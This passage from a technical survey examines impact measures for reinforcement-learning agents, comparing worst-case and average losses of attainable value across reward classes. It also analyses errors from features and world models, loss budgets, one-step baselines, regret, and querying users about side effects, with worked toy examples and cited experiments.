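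With γ = 0.996, the largest possible difference in score is 250, so the mean advantage is about 6 percent of the maximum in Options and 0.5 percent in Damage. The sampling error on the proportions is about three percentage points, so AUP's success rate in Damage is indistinguishable from 50 percent. The researchers were unsure why the two gridworlds differed.

Under the reward the designers intended, which gives 1 for being at the goal and −2 for the side effect, AUP's advantage was 472 in Options and 495 in Damage. This reward has a range of 3, while the random rewards have a range of 1, so the figures need to be divided by 3 for comparison. That gives 157 in Options, ten times the mean for a random reward, and 165 in Damage, about 135 times the mean. AUP therefore helped far more under the intended reward than the random ones would suggest. In another environment, the average loss over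 random rewards could be small even though the loss under the intended reward is large.

When Turner and colleagues reversed the sign of the intended reward, AUP scored 2 lower than the other agent in Options and 20 lower in Damage. AUP had therefore kept most of its ability to pursue the opposite goal.

The researchers also removed the absolute value from AUP's penalty, so that the agent was penalized for an average gain in attainable value and rewarded for an average loss. It behaved exactly as before and received the same scores. This is hard to reconcile with the usual explanation that AUP avoids side effects by penalizing losses, since one would then expect rewarding losses to cause more side effects. These two gridworlds therefore provide little evidence about which changes an agent should be penalized for.

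These scores measure how an agent does under typical rewards drawn from one distribution, so none of them bounds the loss over a whole class of rewards. AUP did not score higher for hundreds of the sampled rewards. Even if it had scored higher for all 1,000, the designer could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it does so for at least 99.7 percent of rewards from that distribution, and the worst reward could be among the rest.

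The AUP penalty has the same limitation. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* shows that when the auxiliary rewards are drawn at random, the penalty is a Monte Carlo estimate of the average absolute change in attainable value. More samples make the estimate more accurate, but it remains an estimate of the average rather than the maximum.

### One broken machine among many

The difference between the average and the maximum can be very large. Suppose a factory robot can operate any one of d machines at a time, or none. Feature i is the share of its discounted time that it spends on machine i. The feature set F is then the convex hull of 0 and the d unit vectors. An action breaks machine 1 permanently, which removes the first unit vector and leaves the set G. For weights w, the loss is

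h_F(w) − h_G(w) = max{ 0, w₁ − max(0, w₂, …, w_d) }.

With weights in the box [−1,1]^d, the worst-case loss is 1 for every d. The weights (1,0,…,0) attain it, because under this reward only machine 1 has any value.

Now suppose the designer draws every weight independently and uniformly from [−1,1]. A reward reveals the loss only if machine 1 has the largest weight and that weight is positive. At least one weight is positive with probability 1 − 2^−d, and each machine is equally likely to have the largest, so the probability of seeing any loss is

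(1 − 2^−d)/d.

To find the probability of a loss of at least c, fix w₁ at some value between c and 1. Every other weight must then be at most w₁ − c, which has probability ((1 + w₁ − c)/2)^(d−1). Averaging over w₁ gives

P(loss ≥ c) = ((1 − c/2)^d − 2^−d)/d.

For c = ½, this is (0.75^d − 0.5^d)/d. Integrating the formula over c from 0 to 1 gives the mean loss, which is close to 2/(d(d + 1)), or roughly 2/d², when d is large.

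| Machines | Probability of any loss | Mean loss | Probability of a loss of at least ½ | Chance that 30 samples show no loss | Chance that 30 samples show no loss of at least ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.167 | 0.156 | Below 0.001% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.018 | 0.0055 | 4% | 85% |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.0048 | 0.00016 | 21% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.0002 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 74% | Almost 100% |

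With 100 machines, a sample of 30 random rewards shows no loss about 74 percent of the time. About 300 samples would give a 95 percent chance of seeing some loss, but a 95 percent chance of seeing a loss of at least ½ would take more than 900 trillion. When a random reward does reveal the damage, the average loss is only about 0.02, so a 2 percent error in a learned Q-function would be enough to hide it.

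The designer can find the full loss with just 100 rewards by testing one machine at a time, but only because the robot can never use two machines at once. In other cases, such as the drained battery, testing features one at a time can miss a loss that involves a combination of them.

Sampling does much better if the robot can run all the machines at the same time. F is then the box [0,1]^d, and breaking machine 1 reduces attainable value by max(w₁, 0), whatever the other weights are. The loss is positive for half of the random rewards and averages ¼, while the worst-case loss is still 1. Sampling is therefore least reliable when the robot must choose one option over others, because losing an option then matters only under rewards for which it was the best one.

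### Why small samples were enough in the gridworlds

In the gridworlds, the agent's options also compete, since it can be in only one state at a time. But the side effects remove a large share of the options. If an action breaks k of the 100 machines instead of one, the probability of seeing a loss under a random reward is about k/100. For k = 50, the chance of seeing no loss in 30 samples is about one in a billion.

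The gridworlds resemble this case. Each state has its own random reward, and with γ close to 1, an agent that can stop anywhere earns approximately the highest reward among the states it can reach. Once the crate is in the corner, the agent can no longer reach any state where the crate is elsewhere. If that removes half of the reachable states, half of all random rewards show a loss, and five samples all miss it only 3 percent of the time. If a side effect removed one state in a hundred, five samples would miss it 95 percent of the time.

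This also makes the correlation that Turner and colleagues describe more precise. Attainable values rise and fall together when they depend on something shared, such as the agent's time, its position or whether it is switched on. In one of their everyday examples, someone who goes hiking cannot get to the airport as quickly.

Small samples of rewards should miss the damage when an action ruins one of many separate objects in a large environment and the agent still has good alternatives for almost every goal. For example, deleting one file from a large archive could greatly harm the file's owner while barely changing the agent's ability to achieve randomly sampled goals. The gridworlds do not test this case because each has one prominent side effect. A SafeLife score that adds up the disturbance of all green cells does not test it either.

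For larger environments, Turner and colleagues suggest using rewards related to the agent's work. A designer might first train the agent to handle vases, clean and make widgets, then use the learned Q-functions as the auxiliary list for a more ambitious task. This makes a small sample much more informative about vases, dirt and widget-making equipment, but the designer has to know in advance which kinds of things need protection.

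### The case for averages

A large worst-case loss may come from a reward that nobody has. In the factory, the full loss of 1 requires a weight of 1 on machine 1 and no positive weight on any other machine. If the owner values several machines about equally, breaking one reduces the attainable value only a little, because the robot can work on another. An agent that refused to risk any machine because of the worst case might give up a lot of useful work to protect an implausible goal.

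The worst-case loss can also fail to distinguish small accidents from large ones. Breaking 50 of the 100 machines has a worst-case loss of 1, the same as breaking a single machine. The mean loss rises nearly a hundredfold, from 0.0002 to about 0.019, so only the mean gives a robot choosing between the two accidents a reason to prefer the smaller one.

A theoretical argument also supports using averages. In Turner and colleagues' model, an agent learns the correct reward only later. Its best policy depends on average attainable value, so the worst reward counts only in proportion to its probability.

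The argument depends on having the right probabilities, which Turner and colleagues acknowledge are hard to specify. Drawing weights uniformly from a box is convenient, but there is no reason to think it describes anyone's uncertainty about the correct reward, and most rewards drawn this way don't represent anyone's preferences.

Suppose the owner's business depends on exactly one of the 100 machines, and each is equally likely to be that one. The mean loss from breaking machine 1 is then 0.01, about fifty times the mean under uniform weights, though the feature sets and the worst-case loss are the same. A designer who relies on an average therefore has to justify the distribution. The worst-case loss requires a class of rewards but no distribution over them, and the designer can narrow that class to exclude implausible rewards.

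## Errors from the choice of features and from the world model

A bound on the worst-case change covers only the rewards in the class, and it depends on the model that produced the feature sets. Few owners' rewards are exact weighted sums of the designer's features, and models are rarely exactly right. The designer can bound the effect of both errors, but the bounds grow quickly as γ approaches 1.

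### Rewards outside the class

Suppose the true reward r differs from some w·φ by at most ε at every state and action. Under any single policy, the two rewards then earn totals that differ by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). If two functions never differ by more than some amount, neither do their maxima, so

|V_r(s) − V_w(s)| ≤ ε/(1 − γ) for every state s.

An impact measure subtracts one attainable value from another, and the errors in the two values can have opposite signs, so the computed change is off by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). Chen, Wang and Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Quotient Models*, prove a bound of the same size for comparing first actions when the agent follows a fixed policy afterwards.

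At γ = 0.99, the bound is 200ε. If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, attainable values lie between 0 and 100.

| Largest error ε in the reward | Possible error in the change | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1 | One step of full reward |
| 0.025 | 5 | A five-step detour, which costs 4.9 |
| 0.1 | 20 | A fifth of the largest possible loss |
| 0.5 | 100 | The largest possible loss |

The features must reproduce the true reward to within about 2.5 percent of its range in every state to distinguish a five-step detour from no impact. The last row requires no knowledge of the reward, because the constant ½ is within 0.5 of every reward between 0 and 1.

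An omitted feature can make the error as large as the bound allows. Suppose the robot's features record work, flowers and a constant, and an action deletes the owner's photographs without affecting anything else. The robot can still achieve the same feature totals, so F equals G and the worst-case change is zero. But an owner whose reward is 1 for every step on which the photographs exist loses all 100 units of attainable reward. Any choice of weights gives the same reward to a state with the photographs and the same state without them, so the best approximation to the owner's reward is the constant ½. That gives ε = ½ and a bound of 100, which equals the true loss. A better planner would not reduce the error, because the computed distance was already exact.

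### One feature for every state

If rewards depend only on the state, the designer can reduce ε to zero by giving every state its own indicator feature. The measure then covers every such reward, but it no longer distinguishes a small permanent change from a large one.

Let the weights lie between 0 and 1 and multiply values by 1 − γ. Suppose the agent could stay in state s forever, and an action takes it to s′ instead. Under the reward that is 1 in s and 0 elsewhere, the attainable value in s is 1. From s′, the agent first has to return, which takes some number of steps T, and its attainable value is the highest E[γ^T] that any policy can achieve. The loss under this reward is 1 minus that number. The earlier bound for changes the agent can undo shows that no other reward in the class gives a larger loss, because the diameter D is 1 here. Hence

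worst-case loss = 1 − (highest achievable E[γ^T]).

This is the unreachability of s, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues replaced with relative reachability. Any action that rules out a return to s gets the maximum penalty of 1, whether it is eating a biscuit, posting a letter or burning down the house. The designer's limit therefore permits all three actions if it is 1 and none of them if it is lower. Allowing weights between −1 and 1 raises the maximum to 2, but the same actions still receive it.

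### Coverage and discrimination

Adding a feature without changing the limits on the existing weights enlarges the reward class, so it cannot raise ε or lower the worst-case loss. The table shows the effect for a room with 100 vases, where all damage is permanent, weights lie between 0 and 1, and the robot could have left everything as it was.

| Features | One vase broken | Fifty vases broken | Floor scratched |
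|---|---|---|---|
| Share of vases that are whole | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One feature per vase | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| One feature per state | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, the measure scores breaking an heirloom at 0.01, although this is a total loss for an owner who cares only about that heirloom. In the last row, the measure captures that loss and also detects the scratch, but it gives the robot no reason to stop after the first vase. In the middle row, it ranks accidents to the vases sensibly because the designer already knew that vases matter and that each one counts separately. When choosing features, a designer therefore still has to list much of what the agent should leave alone.

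### Errors in transition probabilities

Let p be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, over all states and actions. To see how far a feature set can move, imagine running the same policy in the world and in the model, with the two runs taking the same step whenever they can. They separate with probability at most p per step, so after t steps they still agree with probability at least (1 − p)^t. As long as they agree, they collect the same features. Afterwards, their features differ by at most D per step. With values multiplied by 1 − γ, the two feature expectations therefore differ by at most

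δ = D · (1 − γ) · Σ_t γ^t · [1 − (1 − p)^t] = D · γp/(1 − γ + γp).

Every point of the true feature set is thus within δ of a point in the modeled set, and vice versa, so the Hausdorff distance between the sets is at most δ.

Textbooks usually give a simpler version, the simulation lemma. In terms of p and D, the form stated in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) bounds the difference by D·γp/(1 − γ). *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) proves a tight bound and shows that the classic bound is its best linear approximation for small errors. The classic bound becomes loose when the model is poor or γ is close to 1.

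Since an impact measure compares two sets, the verifier must allow for an error of δ in each. The table uses γ = 0.99 and D = 1, so the largest possible loss is 1.

| Misplaced probability p | Movement of one set, δ | Addition to the bound, 2δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

A model that is 99 percent accurate at every step therefore guarantees almost nothing. Including the error from the features, the bound is

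true loss ≤ computed upper bound + 2δ + 2ε.

For a witness reward, the verifier subtracts 2δ from the computed loss. It does not need to subtract 2ε, because the witness belongs to the class. The owner's reward may still differ from the witness.

The condition on p is strict because it applies to every state. If the model represents a one-way door as a two-way door, it misplaces all the probability for one action in one state, and p is 1. Averaging the error doesn't solve this. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that weights each error by how often the policy visits that state and action in the model. For a policy that uses the door once, on its first step, this bound is 198 at γ = 0.99, although no value can exceed 100. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements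 have to come from training the model differently rather than from sharper analysis of the lemma.

The guarantees are weaker still when an agent reuses policies it learned under other transition probabilities. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) bounds the resulting loss with a term proportional to 1/(1 − γ)³. The exponent is high because the value estimates use the new probabilities only for the first step, and any of the reused policies may determine the next action. At γ = 0.99, with rewards between −1 and 1 and no other estimation errors, assigning one transition in 20,000 to the wrong next state raises the bound to 200, the largest possible loss.

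Their experiment gave much better results than the bound guarantees. In a 3×4 gridworld, they varied how often the agent's moves succeed and how much each step costs. They trained on four combinations of these parameters and tested on a grid of 620 combinations, telling the agent the true parameters each time. Their method chose the optimal action in 93.6 percent of states on average, compared with 86.7 percent for successor features that do not represent the transition probabilities. The mean error in its values was 0.063, compared with 0.131 for those successor features.

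A version that trained with a single step cost had the largest value error of the four methods, 0.263, but the second-best accuracy, 91.3 percent. An agent can act well on badly wrong values if it ranks the actions correctly. An impact measure needs accurate values because it subtracts the values themselves.

### Learned features and average tasks

A designer who doesn't know which features matter can let an algorithm learn them from experience that contains no rewards. The most evidence about learned features comes from research on zero-shot reinforcement learning, in which an agent has to perform a new task without further training.

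*Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (Ollivier, 2025) derives the best features for three kinds of random task: a random reward in every state, a single random goal, and a few rewards scattered at random. In all three cases, the best features are the reward functions under which the choice of action matters most, relative to the size of the reward. In a deterministic environment with γ close to 1, these features describe variations over long distances.

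The result concerns maximizing the average return over tasks, and it assumes a strong penalty that keeps the agent close to a reference policy. Ollivier gives no algorithm for learning the features, and shows that one obvious approach, choosing them by their average error in the Bellman equation, fails for random rewards and random goals because that error depends only on how many independent features there are.

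*Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2023) tested 11 methods on 13 tasks in a maze and with simulated walking bodies. The agents learned 50 features, or 100 in the maze, from recorded experience. The best method, forward-backward representations, which learns features and policies together, reached 81 percent of the score of an agent trained on the same data with the task's reward. Features based on the graph Laplacian, which vary slowly along the agent's paths, reached 74 percent.

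In the maze, the agent's two coordinates were useless as features, although they describe its position completely. This is because a weighted sum of coordinates rewards moving in one direction, but the agent needs a reward for stopping at a particular place.

Touati and colleagues also show that very few features can be enough to find good policies. On a ring of n positions, the two features cos(2πk/n) and sin(2πk/n) for position k let an agent find the best route to any goal. But a measure based on these features can miss a loss. Suppose the ring has 100 positions, the robot can stay wherever it likes, and an action locks it out of one position. With γ close to 1, travel time hardly matters, and the feature set is a polygon with 100 corners on a circle of radius 1. Losing one corner gives a Euclidean worst-case loss of only 1 − cos(2π/100), or about 0.002, even though an owner who needs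 the robot at exactly that position loses all attainable value.

Optimizing for average performance encourages this kind of omission. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) considers an agent that uses the same policy for a group of rewards. The policy with the best average return is then the optimal policy for the group's mean reward, though this no longer holds if the objective also includes the variance over rewards. If one owner in a hundred needs the locked position and the others have no use for it, the mean reward there is only 0.01.

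Tang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *SUAF*, calculate both the average and the worst-case error for the same features. They keep the immediate reward exact and use k features to approximate how an action affects later rewards under a fixed policy. Their features come from a singular value decomposition, which ranks patterns of influence by their strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …. For m state-action pairs and random rewards of size 1, the mean squared error is

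(1/m) · (γ/(1 − γ))² · (σ²_{k+1} + σ²_{k+2} + …),

while the worst squared error is (γ/(1 − γ))² · σ²_{k+1}. The k strongest patterns minimize both.

If the designer discards a single pattern of strength 0.1 in a problem with 10,000 state-action pairs and γ = 0.99, the typical error is about 0.1, but the worst is 9.9. A test on random rewards would be very unlikely to reveal an error that large. Tang and colleagues also show that if the features must represent the immediate reward as well, the worst-case error cannot reach zero with fewer than |S|(|A| − 1) features, which is 4,000 for 1,000 states and 5 actions.

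The experiments compare eight methods. The table shows how three of them performed in small environments, measured by how much of the gap between the data-collecting policy and the optimal policy each one closed. TD-JEPA learns features by predicting their future values.

| Method | Grid World | Four-room | Taxi | Grid World, held-out tasks | Four-room, held-out tasks | Taxi, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
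| TD-JEPA | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.04 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| Forward-backward | 0.93 | 0.77 | −0.23 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| SUAF | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

The two methods that did best on the original tasks in Grid World and Four-room lost about half or more of their score on held-out tasks. Each held-out score averages only two or three tasks, so even SUAF's lead is limited evidence about unfamiliar rewards. A different method came first in each of four larger control environments. All these scores are average returns on chosen tasks, and a method could do well on all of them even if its features omit the photographs.

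### Learning only what an action changes

Part of the error in a comparison comes from predicting two complete futures and subtracting them. Chen, Wang and Li's counterfactual quotient model learns the difference directly. In training, a simulator starts several runs from the same state, with a different first action in each but the same random events and later actions. Everything the first action does not affect is identical across the runs and cancels in the difference.

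The tests used four simulated control environments, with 64 dimensions of strong noise that the agent cannot influence mixed into everything it observes. The models were given 20,000 starting states and had to pick the best of three or five first actions over 12 steps, for 16 random linear rewards that they had not been trained on. The competing models in the table had the same architecture and size.

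| Environment | Correct action by chance | Quotient model | Successor features | World model | Error in the effect, quotient model | Error in the effect, successor features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 33% | 99.98% | 42% | 25% | 0.000007 | 1.07 |
| Reacher | 20% | 96% | 35% | 26% | 0.04 | 1.01 |
| Cheetah | 20% | 64% | 37% | 27% | 0.45 | 1.01 |
| Walker | 20% | 31% | 27% | 30% | 1.05 | 1.16 |

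The last two columns show squared error relative to the size of the true effect, so a model that always predicted "no effect" would have an error of 1. Successor features had errors slightly above 1 in every environment, although they often ranked actions better than chance. An impact measure computed by subtracting these predictions would mostly measure noise. However, the experiments used deliberately strong noise, and ordinary environments may be easier.

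Learning effects directly looks promising for comparing an action with a no-op, but the test leaves two gaps. Every run continued with the same random actions after the first action, whereas attainable value depends on the best policy for each situation. The scores are also averages over random rewards, so they do not bound the quotient model's error under the least favorable weights, even where it chose almost perfectly.

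### Utilities that are not weighted sums

So far, the owner's preferences have been at least approximately linear in expected feature totals. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, distinguish three ways preferences can be non-linear. The owner may apply a utility function to each step's features before summing over steps, to the feature totals of each run, or to the expected totals over many runs. If the utility function is linear, the same policy is best in all three cases.

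Non-linear utility within a step is easy to include. For example, if injuries increase steeply with collision force, the designer can add "expected injury" as a feature.

The set distance also bounds the loss for many non-linear utilities of expected totals. Suppose a utility differs between any two vectors of totals by at most K times the distance between them. If the worst-case loss is L, then every point of F is within L of some point of G, so the highest attainable utility falls by at most K·L. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) studies a broader case, in which the objective can be any differentiable function of the occupancy measure.

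The worst-case change can miss risks that matter to someone who is risk-averse about individual runs, because the feature set contains only expectations. Suppose a patient needs at least five doses of a medicine. A delivery robot always brings five without the action, but with the action it brings ten or none, with equal probability. Ignoring discounting, the expected total is five in both cases, so the two feature sets are the same single point and the worst-case change is zero. Yet the action lowers the patient's chance of getting enough medicine from 1 to ½.

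Mertens and colleagues illustrate the three kinds of utility with a work schedule. Each day for 30 days, an employer assigns three employees to three tasks that expose them to a toxin. More skilled workers receive smaller doses. The utility of a dose drops steeply around 25 per day and 400 per month. If everyone keeps the task that suits their skill, the most skilled employee receives about 17.5 a day, which is below the daily threshold, but this adds up to about 525 a month, which is above the monthly threshold.

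An agent that optimized daily utility mostly kept this schedule. One that optimized the expected utility of each month rotated the workers, held everyone near 400, and sometimes exceeded the daily limit. One that optimized the utility of the long-run average protected two employees and gave the least skilled one too much, as did an agent that optimized all three criteria at once. Mertens and colleagues present this as a proof of concept. They used only three random seeds and a different learning algorithm for each criterion, so the algorithms may account for some of the differences.

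In principle, the designer can make the utility of a whole run linear by recording the running totals in the state. In the medicine example, a feature for "at least five doses delivered" would capture the loss, but the designer has to know the threshold. If the state includes the number of doses so far, an indicator feature for every state would cover any threshold. But delivering the fifth dose would then count as the maximum loss, because the robot could have stayed at four and can never go back.

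## Keeping the worst case within a budget, and narrowing the reward class

To use the worst-case loss as a safety measure, a designer needs a limit that rules out serious damage but still permits the task. The simplest rule is to allow an action only if a certified upper bound on its loss is at most some ε. Yang applies the same condition to menus, which are feasible if they lose at most ε under every reward in the class.

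The alternative is to subtract λ times the loss from the task reward, as attainable utility preservation (AUP) does with its penalty. Lindner and colleagues point out that λ acts as the Lagrange multiplier of an implied constraint, so for the right λ, the penalized agent behaves like one with a fixed limit. Finding that λ can be hard, because a designer who starts with a high λ and lowers it step by step may jump from a value at which the agent does nothing to one at which it is unsafe.

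### Adding up losses along a path

Let F, G and H be the feature sets of three successive states. For every weight vector w,

h_F(w) − h_H(w) = [h_F(w) − h_G(w)] + [h_G(w) − h_H(w)].

The maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima, and therefore

L_W(F→H) ≤ L_W(F→G) + L_W(G→H).

This triangle inequality holds for any weight set and, by repeating the argument, for any number of steps. If each of 100 steps has a worst-case loss of at most 0.005, then attainable value falls by at most 0.5 in total for every reward in the class. Gains satisfy the same inequality, so a designer who wants to limit both can set a separate budget for each.

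A limit on the loss from each action does not limit the total loss. A robot allowed to lose 1 per action could break a hundred vases one at a time. The designer can instead give the agent a budget for the whole task and subtract each certified loss from it. The agent can then use most of the budget on one necessary action.

The sum can be much larger than the true loss. In the factory where the robot runs one machine at a time, breaking 50 machines one by one uses 50 units of the budget, although the true loss is only 1. This overestimate is useful because it grows with the number of broken machines, but a single action that breaks all 50 still uses only 1 unit.

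Because the measure averages over chance, a budget of 0.1 allows ten separate 1 percent risks of losing 1. The probability that at least one of these losses occurs is nearly 10 percent, and the total loss would then be at least ten times the budget.

### What a one-step baseline leaves uncounted

The budget above compares each state with the one before it. With AUP's one-step baseline, the comparison is instead with doing nothing, which leaves out part of the loss. For any weights w,

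V_w(s) − Q_w(s,a) = [V_w(s) − Q_w(s,no-op)] + [Q_w(s,no-op) − Q_w(s,a)].

The left side is the total value lost by choosing action a instead of the best action. A one-step baseline limits only the second bracket. The first bracket is the value lost by doing nothing, which never counts against the agent.

Suppose a robot sets a vase on a conveyor belt, where it will fall and break unless the robot takes it off at the next step. With γ = 0.99 and values multiplied by 1 − γ, setting the vase down uses about 0.01 of the robot's budget, because the vase spends one step away from its shelf. The robot then does nothing and the vase breaks. This step uses none of the budget because doing nothing is also the baseline, so the robot has caused a loss of about 1 while using only about 0.01 of its budget.

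The designer can include both brackets by comparing F(s,a) with the full set F(s). Doing nothing then incurs a penalty too, but so do losses that the agent cannot prevent. If two vases are falling and the robot can catch only one, every available action loses a vase, and a strict limit permits none of them. With the one-step baseline, catching either vase incurs no penalty.

A simulated rollout of inaction would detect this delayed effect, but Lindner and colleagues object that the simulated agent cannot follow up on what it has started. For example, a robot that jumps cannot prepare for its landing. They suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead. The forum post *stepwise inaction and non indexical impact measures* argues that simulated inaction also fails when the agent has built a second agent that continues to act.

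### Other people's options

The attainable value in all these formulas is the agent's, and a person's options can shrink while the agent's stay the same. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) describe a factory with only one key, which two agents each need to make a box. If the first agent cares only about its own reward, it leaves with the key, and the second gets a reward of −123. Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the second agent's reward to −33. A measure based on the first agent's attainable value gives it no reason to return the key, because it can still open the factory while it holds the key.

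Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues add the expected returns of other agents to the first agent's reward. They compare three versions of this reward in a gridworld where the agent plays with a doll and then leaves it for others. When the agent maximizes the average return, it leaves the doll close to most of the other agents. When it maximizes the worst return, it minimizes the doll's distance to the agent furthest away. When it gets no credit for improvements, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would harm one of the others.

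*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the same criticism of AUP and the future-task method. It prioritizes a constraint on harm to the affected person over the agent's own objective.

A designer could make the same change to the set distance by replacing F(s) with the set of feature totals that a person can achieve from s. The proofs would still apply, but the designer would need a model of what people can do. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open the similar problem of how to obtain realistic value functions for other agents.

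### When the limit forbids the task

The most serious objection to a worst-case limit is that it can forbid all useful action, because almost every task uses something up and a broad enough reward class contains a reward that values that thing.

Suppose a robot has to bake bread with the last of the flour. It can bake carefully, or it can save effort by taking a route that breaks a vase. The features are bread, flour and the intact vase, values are normalized, and γ is close to 1. If the robot waits, it can still keep the flour, bake later or throw the flour away. Once it has baked, the flour is gone. The loss from careful baking under weights w is therefore

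max{ 0, w_flour − max(w_bread, 0) },

and careless baking adds max(w_vase, 0). The table shows the worst-case losses for several weight sets, and which actions a limit of 0.2 permits. Any weight that a row does not mention lies between −1 and 1.

| What the designer assumes | Careful baking | Careless baking | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 1 | 2 | Neither |
| Bread weight at least 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Neither |
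| Bread weight at least 0.5, flour weight at most 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.1 | Careful only |
| Flour weight at most 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | Careful only |
| Bread worth at least as much as flour | 0 | 1 | Careful only |
| The same, and vase weight at most 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | Both |

In the first row, the loss of 1 comes from a reward that values unopened flour and gives no weight to bread. Raising the limit to 1 would permit careful baking, but it would also let the robot break the vase for no reason. Narrowing the reward class permits careful baking while still protecting the vase. To narrow it, the designer only needs to know that the owner prefers bread to unopened flour, not the exact weights. But if the designer wrongly assumes that the vase hardly matters, the robot may break it, as the last row shows.

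A penalty can handle this example without narrowing the reward class. If the bread is worth 1 to the robot and the careless route saves 0.1, the robot bakes carefully for any λ between 0.1 and 1. But the designer has to find this range, and Lindner and colleagues cite Armstrong and Levinstein's warning that the useful range can be very small.

For some tasks, no λ produces the behavior the designer wants. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant with a penalty on the total mass of its waste. One reaction produces a small amount of toxic waste, and another produces a larger amount of harmless waste such as oxygen. The agent either chooses the toxic reaction or, if the penalty is high enough, shuts down the plant. The toxic reaction can also have the smaller worst-case loss. If each waste product is a feature with a weight between −1 and 1, the loss is 1 for 1 tonne of toxin and 3 for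 3 tonnes of oxygen. If the designer limits the weight on oxygen to between −0.01 and 0.01, the loss for oxygen falls to 0.03, and the harmless reaction becomes the better choice.

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna agreed with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah that an impact measure probably cannot be both independent of human values and useful. The calculations above support this view for the set distance. The designer has to supply some information about values, but much less than a complete reward function. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high impact score could prompt the agent to ask for feedback, and the agent could use a witness reward to choose its question. In the kitchen, it would ask whether the owner would ever prefer the flour to the bread.

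### Regret and questions about rewards

Regan and Boutilier study how an agent can learn enough about an unknown reward by asking questions. They measure a policy's regret, which is how far its value falls short of the best policy's value under the true reward. For a policy with feature expectation y, the regret under weights w is V_w(s) − w·y. The policy's maximum regret is its largest regret over all rewards still possible, and a minimax-regret policy minimizes this maximum.

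Regret differs from a loss of attainable value because the policy stays fixed after the reward is revealed. The errand robot with a full battery has lost no options, so its worst-case loss is zero. But if the weights lie between −1 and 1 and the robot must commit to one policy before learning them, the best it can do is choose each errand with probability ½, which gives a maximum regret of 1. The worst-case loss is therefore the right measure if the owner can correct the agent later, and regret is better suited to an agent that may never be corrected. A policy's maximum regret is also an upper bound on the worst-case loss from its first action, because re-planning after that action can't do worse than continuing with the policy.

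Many methods for uncertain rewards use the maximin criterion instead, which chooses the policy with the highest value under its least favorable reward. Suppose a cautious plan earns 1 under either of two possible rewards, while an ambitious plan earns 0 under the first and 10 under the second. Maximin selects the cautious plan, but minimax regret selects the ambitious one, because the ambitious plan's regret is at most 1 while the cautious plan's can reach 9.

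In Regan and Boutilier's method, the agent starts with an upper and a lower bound on the reward for each action in each state. It asks whether a reward is at least the midpoint of its interval, so each answer halves that interval. To focus on rewards that could change its decision, the agent chooses each question by weighting the width of each interval by how often the current policy, or the policy that most outperforms it, takes that action in that state.

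The method was tested on 20 random problems with 10 states and 5 actions, using simulated users who always answered correctly. On average, the agent could prove that its policy was optimal after fewer than 100 questions about 50 unknown rewards. It had a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions, but could not yet prove it. At the end, the combined width of the intervals was still 67.8 percent of its original value, but the remaining uncertainty no longer affected the choice of policy.

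A larger test, on dividing computing resources between two servers, had 900 combinations of state and action. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, and the agent asked about only 12 percent of the combinations. An agent that used maximin asked about 68 percent of them and did worse on every measure. The exact regret calculation was feasible only for small problems, so this test used an approximation that took less than three seconds each time.

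The same kind of question can narrow the class in the kitchen. Suppose the owner's weight on flour is 0.1. If the robot asks whether the weight is at least 0, then 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the answers narrow the range to between 0 and 0.125. The worst-case loss from careful baking falls from 1 to 0.125, below the limit of 0.2. The vase remains protected, because the robot has asked nothing about it.

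Correct answers can only shrink the class, so they never raise a loss the designer has already certified. A wrong answer can exclude the owner's true reward, and the guarantee then no longer covers that reward. One likely source of wrong answers, which Regan and Boutilier mention, is that people may confuse a state's immediate reward with its long-term value. An owner might rate flour highly because it makes bread, which would count the bread's value twice. Their experiments used simulated users, so they could not show how often people make this mistake.

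### Questions about side effects

People may find it easier to say which changes they would accept than to put numbers on rewards. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of the environment into those the agent may change, those it must not change, and those whose status is unknown. The agent treats an unknown feature as forbidden until the user gives permission to change it. It finds its best safe policy with the linear program for occupancy measures, adding the constraint x(s,a) = 0 for every state in which a forbidden or unknown feature has changed.

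This rule is stricter than a limit on attainable value because it also rules out temporary changes. An agent without permission to change a door cannot open it and close it again, even if doing so removes no options. Zhang and colleagues describe an extension that lets the user allow a change provided the agent reverses it by the end.

To save the user's time, the agent first works out which questions could matter. It plans as if every unknown feature were free to change and notes which features the resulting policy changes. It then forbids combinations of those features and plans again, until no new features appear. In one example, a robot has to reach a switch, and a carpet, several boxes and several doors may be in its way. There is one box that the best policy never moves and one door that it never opens, whatever the user allows, so the robot doesn't need to ask about them.

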